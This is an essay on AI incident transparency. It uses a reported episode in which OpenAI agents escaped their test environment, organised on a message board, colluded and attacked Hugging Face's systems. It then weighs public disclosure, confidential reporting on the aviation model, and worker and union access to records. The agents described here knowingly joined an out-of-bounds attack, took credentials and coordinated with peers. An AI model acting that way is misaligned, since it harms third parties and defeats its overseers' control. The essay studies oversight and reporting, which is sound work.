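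Hugging Face published a post-mortem of 23 printed pages on 27 July. The next day, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement. Forlini (2026) contrasts the two in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Most of the answers came on 26 August, five weeks after the first statement.

| Question | Who asked | What was public by early September |
|---|---|---|
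| How well had OpenAI isolated the agents? | Casper | Answered: OpenAI described the test environment and its flaws |
| What instructions and incentives did they have? | Casper | Partly answered: OpenAI and METR described them, but neither published the task prompt |
| How far did the models differ from public ones? | Casper | Answered by OpenAI, but outsiders had no access to the main model |
| How hard was it to stop them? | Casper | Answered, with dates |
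| Did the models collude? | Greenblatt | Answered: yes, on a large scale |
| Had OpenAI seen similar incidents before? | Arnold and Llerena | Partly answered: it described several but gave no total |

Schulman had pictured a lead agent with subordinates, but METR found that about 1,200 agents had organised themselves through the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, partly because they tended to help their "peers".

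OpenAI's answer to Casper's question about public models was fairly reassuring. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But outsiders could not repeat this test on the unreleased model that powered 95% of the agents. Jackson and Ford (2026) pointed out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the outside investigators never had access to that model.

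In its update of 28 July, OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated the research prototype. In its longer August report, OpenAI wrote that by 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but that they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. These statements don't quite conflict, since the family had more than one version. But a reader of the July update would have thought the shutdown was finished, and could learn only from the August report that it wasn't.

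Greg Casar, a member of Congress, pressed for more. In a letter of 10 August, published by Rep. Casar's office, he asked OpenAI to release the logs publicly. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its existing publications and the outside investigation. Casar (2026) called this insufficient two days later and listed what he still wanted to know:

- How many times had OpenAI's models gained unauthorised internet access during training or testing?
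- How had OpenAI rated the danger of the models under its own safety framework, and were the required safeguards in place before the test?
- What happened to the credentials and data that the agents took?
- Had OpenAI told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident?

On the last of these, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. Casar complained that OpenAI's reply to him did not name any of those authorities.

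It's unclear how much the public questions achieved. OpenAI had promised more details in its first statement, so it might have published much the same report without being asked. But the questions gave outsiders a list to check the report against, and Greenblatt later became one of the three outside investigators.

### What supporters would publish

Supporters disagree about how much of the raw record to release. Casar and Schulman asked for logs or transcripts, as did Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who wanted OpenAI to release the agents' traces "so the entire research community can study what happened", according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI's technical report released far less. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it contained almost no verbatim reasoning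 from the models or from OpenAI's employees. The accompanying blog post did quote some short fragments of the models' reasoning.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Redwood Research proposes that developers compile the evidence into a risk report rather than write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The report would cover incidents, security failures and mistakes that could matter more later. It would also cover whether the company had kept its safety commitments, what employees thought of the risks, and which dangers the evidence could not rule out. It should give readers all the significant information the company has for estimating the risk, but it would not have to state how high the risk is.

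The main argument for risk reports over safety cases is that a researcher who has to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. The company would probably carry on even if the argument failed, so the researcher would be under pressure to make the case look good. Redwood Research admits that the writers of a risk report could also be pressured to play down concerns, but their job would at least be to set out the strongest evidence on both sides. Redwood also thinks existing safety policies are too weak and vague for readers to learn much from a report on compliance.

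Redwood itself raises a good objection to this. Developers should bear the burden of proof, and a safety case makes that burden explicit. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. If a thin safety case fails, the natural conclusion is that the company should stop, but readers may conclude from a thin risk report with nothing alarming in it that the company can go ahead.

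Redwood agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a failed safety case would stop a developer. It expects developers to write bad safety cases and governments to do little about them. As a compromise, a developer could include a safety case in its risk report and let reviewers criticise it. This seems better while no authority can halt a developer whose safety case fails. The argument for safety cases would be much stronger if an authority gained that power.

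Supporters also differ on timing. Wildeford wants companies to disclose new capabilities soon after noticing them, to give the public more time to prepare. A system card published at release comes too late for this, because the company may have used the model internally for months. Periodic reports are slower, but METR and others have argued that they spare companies from rushing assessments before a launch, as Arnold and Llerena note. A developer could do both by publishing a short notice when it finds a dangerous capability and a fuller account in its next risk report.

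Redwood wanted companies to start trials right away, but it did not ask for the full version of its proposal yet. It suggested that the full version could start once AI could substantially speed up AI research, for example by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or once nobody could confidently rule out a catastrophe. It thought every frontier developer had already reached that second trigger.

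Nearly all supporters accept some redaction. One reader of Transformer's article replied that calls for transparency were becoming "a mantra" and asked for workable mechanisms. Redwood proposes one, in which the company publishes a redaction policy. The company could remove intellectual property that has little to do with risk, and possibly very dangerous information hazards, though it is harder to say whether this would make red-team findings safe to publish. It would have to flag any cut that hid something important. Named outside reviewers with no financial ties to the company would see the full version and say publicly whether the cuts followed the policy and whether they removed key evidence.

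The breach investigation partly followed this approach. OpenAI let METR and Redwood describe the broad terms of their work but could redact any other non-public information. METR's statement on the redactions gave readers an outside check, but no published policy limited what OpenAI could remove.

### Can the public use the records?

Most people could not interpret records like these, which is a common objection to publishing them, but they don't need to if specialists and journalists can do it for them. OpenAI's talk in August was short and dense, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, turned it into a dated timeline within two days. He wondered whether OpenAI had said "training" when it meant "evaluation", so he checked the recording and found that the agents' misbehaviour had begun in training. This matters because training can reinforce such behaviour, whereas an evaluation only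 measures it.

Readers of public reports also make mistakes, but others can correct them. In late July, news reports said that OpenAI's agents had accessed the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Hugging Face then amended its own account to clarify that the agents had entered an application run by one of Modal's customers, and that Modal's infrastructure was intact.

The objection is stronger against raw logs. The three outside investigators had only six days on site, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of the reading. He also said that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" near the end, after they received much more complete data. Someone who downloaded a random sample of transcripts could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. That risk is a reason to publish logs with an explanation and to give more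 researchers time to study them, but it's a weak reason to withhold the explanation too.

Incident counts can also mislead. A developer that monitors every agent will find more incidents than one that monitors a few, so the more careful company may look worse. Developers would need to publish their counts with the number of agents that ran and the share they monitored.

Another objection is that transparency achieves nothing unless someone can impose consequences. Arnold and Llerena, who favour more reporting, warn that information held by a state agency with little authority is worth little. Casar could criticise OpenAI for withholding the logs, but he threatened no penalty in his letter, and even Alabama's subpoena did not state one. Jackson and Ford likewise object that OpenAI decides what to do about the investigators' findings.

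But people other than regulators can also impose consequences. Once Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, Delangue could ask OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help his company's users build defences. California's attorney general opened an investigation. Customers can leave, and legislators can see which incidents their laws missed. None of them could have acted against OpenAI without knowing its agents were responsible. Whether this pressure makes companies safer is an empirical question that an investigation or a demand for money doesn't settle.

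Publication needs at least one enforceable penalty, for false or missing reports. Grossman and Milgrom's argument only works if companies cannot fake their records, and a promise to publish everything means little if nobody can check that the record is complete. Lawmakers could leave the other consequences to public pressure, but it can do little about incidents that companies conceal.

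## The case for confidential reporting

Supporters of confidential reporting doubt that penalties alone will make a company disclose everything when it holds most of the evidence. They argue that people describe their mistakes more candidly, and companies look harder for faults, when nobody will use the report against them. They think a candid private report to a government office or another developer can prevent more harm than a guarded public one.

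State and European laws already keep AI incident reports largely confidential, but without a safe harbour a developer may still worry that the officials who read its report will use it against the company.

### What a developer stands to lose

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons developers are reluctant to report: they could lose trade secrets, damage their reputation, expose themselves to lawsuits, and take these risks while their competitors stay silent. Some of the coauthors worked at Google DeepMind, so they probably knew these worries firsthand, though their employer also had an interest in how governments dealt with them.

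An AI agent's records can reveal a lot about how a company builds its products. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. A full description may include the agent's code, memory, tools and messages, which would interest competitors. The experts also worried that reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. Confidentiality therefore depends heavily on how well the office receiving the reports can keep hackers out.

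Fear of lawsuits is a common reason people in other industries don't report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). In one survey the paper cites, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the other side in a lawsuit could not demand the reports, though what they actually do may differ. Wei and Heim also warn that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect a court to see them. A disclosure rule could then reduce the evidence available to everyone, including the company's own safety staff.

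The fear of competitors is a weaker argument for secrecy, because a law that made every developer publish would spread the burden more evenly.

### The incentive as an inequality

Suppose that public exposure of an incident would cost a developer D, in lost customers, lawsuits and so on. If the developer hides the incident, there is a probability p that it comes out anyway. The developer then pays D plus a penalty, F, for hiding it. A developer that only wants to keep its costs down will disclose when:

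D < p(D + F)

Suppose the developer loses 100 if the incident is exposed (D), and a hidden incident has a 0.3 chance of being discovered (p). If the penalty for hiding it is F, the developer's expected loss from hiding it is 0.3 × (100 + F). This is more than 100 only if F exceeds about 233, which is more than twice the loss from exposure.

Now suppose the developer can report confidentially at a cost of only 20. A hidden incident that comes out still costs 100, so hiding it costs 30 on average, even without a penalty. The developer reports, because 20 is less than 30.

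The result depends heavily on p:

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty needed if reporting is public (cost 100) | Penalty needed if reporting is confidential (cost 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 900 | More than 100 |
| 30% | More than 233 | None |
| 50% | More than 100 | None |

Confidentiality reduces the penalty needed in every row, but the 10% row still requires one. Near misses are likely to fall in that row, since they often leave no victim to complain and only a few employees may know about them.

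The example also suggests why a state with small fines might offer confidentiality. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so if the example's costs are in millions of dollars, then F is 1. A developer would then publish only if it thought the incident was at least 99% likely to come out, but it would report confidentially if it thought the chance was above about 20%.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. It treats the developer as a single calculating person, but some employees will report because they think it is right. It also assumes that a confidential report stays confidential. If there were a 10% chance of a leak that cost the developer another 100, the average cost of reporting would rise from 20 to 30, and the developer would no longer gain by it. Most importantly, the inequality counts only the developer's costs and leaves out people who could have protected themselves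 if they had known about the incident.

The inequality also applies only if the developer knows about the incident, and a developer can avoid finding out. If it doesn't look, it still faces a 30% chance of an exposure that would lose it 100, an average loss of 30, but no penalty, because it has hidden nothing. If it looks, finds the incident and has to publish it, it loses 100. Raising F doesn't help, because F applies only to developers that hide what they know. With a confidential channel, a developer that looks loses 20, which is less than the average loss of 30 from not looking.

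This is the best argument that confidentiality makes companies look harder for faults. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, though they give no example. The argument has limits, because developers also gain from finding and fixing faults early. A government could also require monitoring directly and punish developers that fail to do it.

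### How aviation protects people who report

The model that supporters cite most often is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the programme in 1975. It asked NASA, the space agency, to handle the reports, because it thought people would share more if their names never reached the regulator. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the system works:

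1. Someone who sees or takes part in an unsafe event sends NASA a report. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers all use the system, and anyone else may. The form has a strip with the reporter's name on it.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The FAA receives both kinds, with the names still attached.
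3. With any other report, NASA may contact the reporter to ask questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. The reporter can use the strip as proof of having filed.
4. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the people in the report. NASA (2021) lists companies among the details it removes. If the hazard is urgent, it promptly alerts the FAA and others who need to know.
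5. NASA publishes its findings for the public, the industry and the FAA. There is also a database of reports going back to 1988, according to the FAA.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, but it can still act if it learns about the same mistake from another source. It may then find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

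- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

A pilot who files a report gives up very little and avoids a penalty if the mistake comes out anyway, which happens with probability p in the inequality.

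Wei and Heim say the system has collected more than two million reports, including information that no other source had provided. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. This is good evidence that people will use a protected channel and that an agency can keep reports confidential for decades. It is weaker evidence that the system improves safety, because the number of reports doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

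### A duty to report, with protection

ASRS is voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) both requires certain workers to report and protects people who do. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain other workers must report events that may pose a significant risk, normally to their employer and within 72 hours of learning about them. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. Employers must also run a voluntary channel for other hazards and for workers who have no duty to report.

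The employer must analyse the reports it receives. If it finds a safety risk, it must send the authorities any preliminary results within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. The authorities can insist on further action if the employer's response is inadequate. A developer that files a short report in California has no comparable duty to explain the cause.

In return, employers may not punish workers over information in a report, whether the worker wrote the report or appears in it. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they learned of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The drafters also intended that a worker who deliberately fails to make a required report should lose the protection, even if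 a colleague has reported the same event. The regulation calls this approach "just culture". The regulation doesn't stop victims from suing under national law.

The European approach makes reporting less risky for honest workers and still penalises those who hide things. But the public sees little of what is reported. Each country must publish a yearly safety review with anonymised, aggregated information, while publishing anonymised individual reports is optional.

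Confidential reporting can keep information from the public even after a disaster. In 2014, a Russian-made missile brought down flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Two Dutch media companies later requested any reports on Ukraine's airspace that Dutch authorities held from before the crash, but the government turned them down, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't can keep info on run-up to MH17 disaster confidential*. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, sided with the government, and its press release *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024) called the confidentiality "justified and proportionate". The reports may have contained nothing important, but the public can't check. People could likewise be refused if they asked what officials had heard before an AI disaster.

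### What other industries suggest for AI

Aviation is the success story, so it may give too rosy a picture. Wei and Heim looked at nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether its goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
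- who sends the reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of people's rights
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether readers can learn who sent a report
- what the recipient does afterwards

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most of its other design choices. People won't volunteer the mistakes that a learning system needs if they expect a fine, but accountability requires someone who can impose one. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely do both well, and suggest that a government with both goals may need two systems. They also found that agencies without regulatory powers tend to run the learning systems, partly because people trust these agencies more.

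Near misses strengthen the case for a learning system. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A law that covers only serious harm would miss most of these incidents and the lessons in them. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow a similar pattern, but if they do, most of the useful lessons would come from events that California's law does not cover.

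But legal duties can produce reports too, not just protection. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers acting under a legal duty submit 90% of the reports in the main database of the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug and device regulator. They also cite Kesari (2023), a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. These reports go to officials who can punish the company, so a reporting system can be useful despite the threat of punishment.

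Protection also doesn't guarantee participation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and had NASA run its version, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Airlines and railroads both reported to NASA, so its reputation alone can't explain aviation's success. Wei and Heim also credit the removal of names, the limits on enforcement and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early.

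The aviation model may not transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details that investigators would need. General-purpose AI can cause harm in almost any industry, so the useful information may be scattered among many companies and users. A regulator that worked as closely with developers as the FAA does with airlines might also start to serve the developers' interests.

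Another difference, at least as important, is that ASRS mainly protects individuals, who often report on events at companies they don't control, while most proposals for AI would protect a company that reports on itself. A developer's lawyers may edit its report to protect its share price, whereas a pilot has little reason to protect an airline's. The closest match to ASRS would be a channel for individual employees, such as the engineer who was on call when an alert came in.

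### Confidential sharing among developers

Kolt and colleagues proposed one of the earlier detailed plans for confidential reporting in AI in 2024, when President Biden's executive order required some developers to give the government their red-team results. Under their plan, developers would share red-team results, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would receive details of how a model was trained.

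Developers would receive information only if they also contributed it, which would prevent free-riding. Competitors would get anonymised reports, while governments that could keep the reports secure would see the developers' names. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers might identify a developer from the tests it ran. This would often be easy because there are so few frontier developers.

They also suggested that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. The threat of losing the deposit would have the same effect as F without a new law. If governments did legislate, Kolt and colleagues favoured safe harbours for developers that report and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

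The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which six large companies share safety information, put a narrower version into practice in 2025. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum argued that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or giving rivals an advantage. It therefore wants governments to make sure sharing information doesn't trigger a legal duty to report it. The Forum also built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

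The Forum objects to broad reporting laws partly because officials could receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if officials expect companies to have already found the cause. The European Code of Practice avoids this problem by accepting a brief first report.

The Forum says its members' first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gives no examples or figures, so outsiders can't check the claim, and its members are the companies that broader reporting laws would bind. The sharing agreement has no separate category for incidents. A developer could describe an agent's misbehaviour as evidence of a dangerous capability, which the agreement covers, but the brief doesn't say that it must.

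Membership is another limit. Hugging Face is not among the six companies, so it would not have been warned about OpenAI's agents even if the Forum's members had shared everything with each other. The Forum hopes to add other frontier developers and to share more with governments, but a company that only hosts other people's models might still be left out.

The three systems make quite different choices on Wei and Heim's list:

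| | ASRS | EU aviation rules | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Individuals to NASA | Workers to employers, and employers to authorities | Member companies to one another |
| Is reporting mandatory? | No | Yes for significant risks, no for other hazards | No |
| Protection | Names removed; limited immunity | Names kept out of official databases; limits on punishment | Members may use the information only for safety and security |
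| What the public receives | Published findings and a database | A yearly anonymised review | Occasional updates from the Forum |

### Cruise's incomplete account

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise stopped in California with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise did not initially tell state regulators about the dragging. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the omission, it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless taxis.

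The Cruise case is awkward for supporters of confidential reporting because a regulator that relies on a company's own account may not know what is missing. Cruise left out what the car did after it had already stopped, which was probably the most important fact for anyone trying to make the software safer. Whether Cruise did so on purpose doesn't matter much, since the regulators would have had the wrong picture either way.

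Supporters could reply that Cruise, unlike people who report to ASRS, was reporting to an agency that could shut down its business, so it had an obvious reason to be guarded. Aviation's protections would not have covered the event either, because NASA passes on accident reports with the names attached. European-style rules would not have protected Cruise if it hid the movement deliberately. The suspension was a large penalty for an incomplete report, and it gave other companies a good reason to be more forthcoming.

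This is a fair defence of aviation's system, but it greatly narrows the case for confidentiality. It means that confidential reporting with immunity suits near misses and honest mistakes, while serious accidents need an investigator who can demand the original data. A developer's promise to report candidly is not a substitute for that power. Cruise's competitor Waymo publishes detailed reports and data on its accidents, and its business has grown quickly. This weakens the claim that companies can't be open without seriously harming their business, though two companies are too few to show that openness helped.

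Aviation's rules, if applied to the Hugging Face breach, would have treated the warning signs differently from the attack. An OpenAI employee who saw the agents' message board in late May could have made a protected report, and an outside agency could have warned other developers to look for the same thing. The July attack would have gone straight to investigators, in a report that identified OpenAI.

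## The case for access by workers and unions

A protected report about the message board would still have needed an OpenAI employee who knew about it and was willing to write. Supporters of worker access want employees and their unions to have a right to read the records, because workers usually see a failure before any official does and often know the system well enough to tell a broken test from a dangerous model.

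Supporters of this access also argue that workers have more bargaining power as a group. A company can ignore or dismiss one engineer who objects to a test, but it can't easily replace several hundred who refuse to run it. OpenAI fired three of its safety staff in autumn 2026, and whatever its reasons, their former colleagues have cause to think that objecting alone is risky.

The Hugging Face breach supports only part of this case. An OpenAI team saw the message board long before any outsider did. But the on-call staff who handled the June alert saw no need to stop the evaluation, so workers can misjudge a record too. Someone who had read both records might have connected them, but it is impossible to know whether a union representative would have done so.

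### Existing rights to safety data

Workers in older industries won access to safety records decades ago, though nearly all of these rights concern harm to the workers themselves. In the United States, many employers must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. Employees, former employees and their unions can ask for it, and the employer must provide a copy by the end of the next business day. A separate rule gives workers access to records of their exposure to toxic substances and to physical hazards such as noise and radiation, which employers must generally keep for 30 years.

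Neither rule would have revealed anything about the breach, because the agents injured nobody at OpenAI and a language model isn't a toxic substance. Software publishers also don't normally have to keep an injury log, because theirs is classed as a low-hazard industry.

The rules on chemicals are a more useful model because they address trade secrets. In 1985 a federal appeals court told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, to narrow its definition of a trade secret. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of Am., AFL-CIO-CLC v. Auchter*, the new definition could not cover a chemical's identity if others could readily discover it by reverse engineering. OSHA (1985) then revised the definition and its rules on workers' access. Today a worker or union representative can request a secret chemical's identity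 in writing, explaining the health need and signing a confidentiality agreement. AI developers could handle requests for the redacted parts of incident reports in much the same way.

Unions have a broader right under American labour law, which requires employers to give them information they need for bargaining. The leading case on safety data began in October 1977 at a Minnesota plant owned by 3M, then called Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing. A union local asked the company for illness and death statistics, the names of all substances at the plant, the results of company health studies and a list of the contaminants that 3M monitored. 3M refused, saying that it kept no such statistics, that the list of substances might reveal trade secrets, and that the union should rely on the company to keep workers safe.

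In April 1982 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces this law, ruled against 3M. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The information was relevant. Workers at the plant handled hazardous substances, and the union's contract required both sides to protect health and safety. The union could hardly bargain over dangers that only the company knew about.
2. The union's need had to outweigh any legitimate interest in confidentiality. For medical data it did, because the union was willing to take records without names.
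3. Only a tiny fraction of the substance names were trade secrets. 3M did not have to hand these over unconditionally, but it had broken the law by refusing even to discuss them. It now had to bargain over the terms on which the union might see them.

The D.C. Circuit upheld this order, along with similar ones against Colgate-Palmolive and Borden, in *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418 v. NLRB* (1983). By then, more than five years after the union's request, the trade secrets were still up for negotiation. In a law review note, John Gevertz criticised the court's approach because it could limit both access to information and the scope of bargaining.

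A union at an AI developer would have most trouble showing that the records are relevant. American employers have to bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, and a break-in at another company is not obviously any of these. The labour board has been strict about complaints made on behalf of other people. In 2004 it ruled that the law did not protect nursing-home staff who had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were complaining about the patients' conditions rather than their own.

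The 3M case suggests a way around this, because the board relied partly on a contract that gave the union an active role in safety. If a union at an AI developer first won a clause that let it help oversee model safety, it could argue that it needed the incident records for that work. But the developer could refuse to negotiate the clause, so this would probably work only where staff already had a lot of leverage. Trade secrets would also be a much bigger obstacle than at 3M, since a much larger share of an agent's logs might be commercially sensitive.

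A union might not be able to get an internal incident report even if its contract has a safety clause. After a fatal accident at a Tennessee mine owned by ASARCO, the union representing the mine's workers asked for the company's own investigation report. The contract required the union to help promote safety, and its representatives had joined the official investigation of the site. As Quimbee's *ASARCO, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* describes, ASARCO refused, arguing that the union could get what it needed from the federal investigators' report and from its own representatives. In 1986 a federal appeals court let the company withhold its report, reasoning that disclosure would discourage frank self-criticism. Supporters of confidential reporting make the same argument.

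British workers have a more direct right to documents. A recognised union, meaning one the employer has accepted for bargaining, can appoint safety representatives, who may inspect and copy documents that health and safety law requires the employer to keep. The employer must also give them the information they need for this role, unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that would substantially injure the business if it came out, for reasons other than its effect on health and safety.

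In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which represents them whether or not they belong to a union. The employer must give the council the information and, on request, the documents it needs for its legal tasks. These tasks include workplace safety and some decisions about technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system the employer uses or plans to use. Council members must keep designated business secrets confidential.

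| Right | Who can use it | Could it reach an AI developer's incident records? |
|---|---|---|
| American injury log | Employees and their unions | Only if the incident hurt a worker |
| American exposure records | Employees and their unions | No, because they cover physical hazards |
| American bargaining information | A union that represents the staff | Possibly, if the contract gives the union a role in model safety |
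| British safety documents | Safety representatives of a recognised union | Mainly where the incident endangered workers |
| German works council information | The elected council | Possibly, if the staff use the model at work or it monitors them |

The German right is probably the most promising, because AI developers use their own models heavily. An agent that reads staff messages or misuses an employee's credentials could fall under a works council's duties even if it injures nobody. But the leading American developers train their models mostly outside Germany, and a German council represents only employees in Germany.

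### Unions and injuries in coal mines

Coal mining offers some evidence on whether unions make dangerous work safer. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. Earlier studies had mostly found that union mines reported at least as many injuries as other mines. This was puzzling, because the United Mine Workers of America had campaigned for safety since 1890.

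Morantz thought part of the explanation might be that non-union mines left minor injuries out of their reports, which would make them look safer than they were. She therefore looked separately at deaths and "traumatic" injuries, which are harder to leave out.

To make the mines comparable, she included only active underground mines that produced bituminous coal. She combined the federal mine-safety regulator's quarterly accident records with Energy Department data on each mine's geology, methods and union status. She then adjusted for differences between the mines, using statistical models designed for counts of events such as injuries.

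Union mines had an estimated 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% fewer deaths than otherwise similar non-union mines (95% confidence intervals). The differences were especially large at bigger mines.

Yet union mines also reported more injuries overall, and more non-traumatic ones. Morantz took this as a sign that union and non-union mines report injuries differently. Union miners may be more willing to report a sprained back, or their managers may be less able to discourage them from reporting it. If that is right, a simple count of injuries would have made the safer mines look more dangerous. Counts of AI incidents could mislead in the same way.

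The study has some weaknesses. Mines did not unionise at random, so those that did may have differed from other mines in ways the data did not capture. Other researchers also can't easily check the results, because Morantz was not allowed to share the Energy Department's data on union status.

It also doesn't isolate the effect of reading safety records, because the union's mine committees carried out their own inspections, accompanied government inspectors and trained miners. In extreme cases, their contract let them shut down a hazardous section of a mine. An AI union that could read incident reports but not stop a test would have much less power, so it would be rash to expect a similar benefit.

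The bigger doubt is that AI workers bear less of the risk than miners did. Miners had a personal stake in the safety records they read, because a miner who ignored a cracked roof could die under it. If an AI engineer ignores an alert, they will probably be unharmed, and another company's staff will have to deal with the damage. AI workers would suffer in a global catastrophe, but so would everyone else, so that risk gives them no special reason to be careful.

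The finding about reporting may transfer better, because it depends less on who gets hurt than on whether workers feel safe writing problems down. That matters just as much for an on-call engineer who sees a strange alert. No one has tested this at an AI developer.

### What a worker may tell outsiders

For now, AI workers who see an alarming record mostly have to rely on whistleblower law and whatever their contracts let them say. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

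In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for workers who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed. They argued that existing law was not enough because it mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

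California's SB 53 met some of these requests. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports, give each person who files one monthly updates, and brief senior management every quarter.

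These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. The list doesn't include journalists or unions, so an engineer who showed a record to a union representative would have to rely on other laws for protection.

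The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former workers. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Workers can report within the company or to an authority. They can go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. A confidentiality agreement can't take these rights away. However, the directive normally protects workers only when they report a breach of the law, and many near misses don't involve a breach.

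Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a developer's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the developer has broken no law. A worker who lost a job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

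Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to report the message board to the government in late May. To be protected under SB 53, the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it showed a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and that would have been hard to argue from notes left by agents. The federal bill might have helped, but only if OpenAI had already failed to respond properly. The law therefore offers the least protection for reporting the warning signs that are most useful to report early.

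All of these laws also depend on the worker already having the information. They may protect an engineer who reports an alarming transcript, but they don't entitle a colleague on another team to read it. A developer could comply with them all and still limit each record to a few employees.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London office started what could become the first union at a frontier developer. Only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted, and 98% of them backed a request for recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted.

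Google turned down the request two weeks later but agreed to talks through Acas, a British body that mediates workplace disputes, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The staff ballot had not yet taken place at the start of December. Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the union would represent about 1,200 people if more of them voted for it than against.

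The union has not publicly asked for incident reports or red-team findings. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists what the workers want:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of Google's abandoned pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
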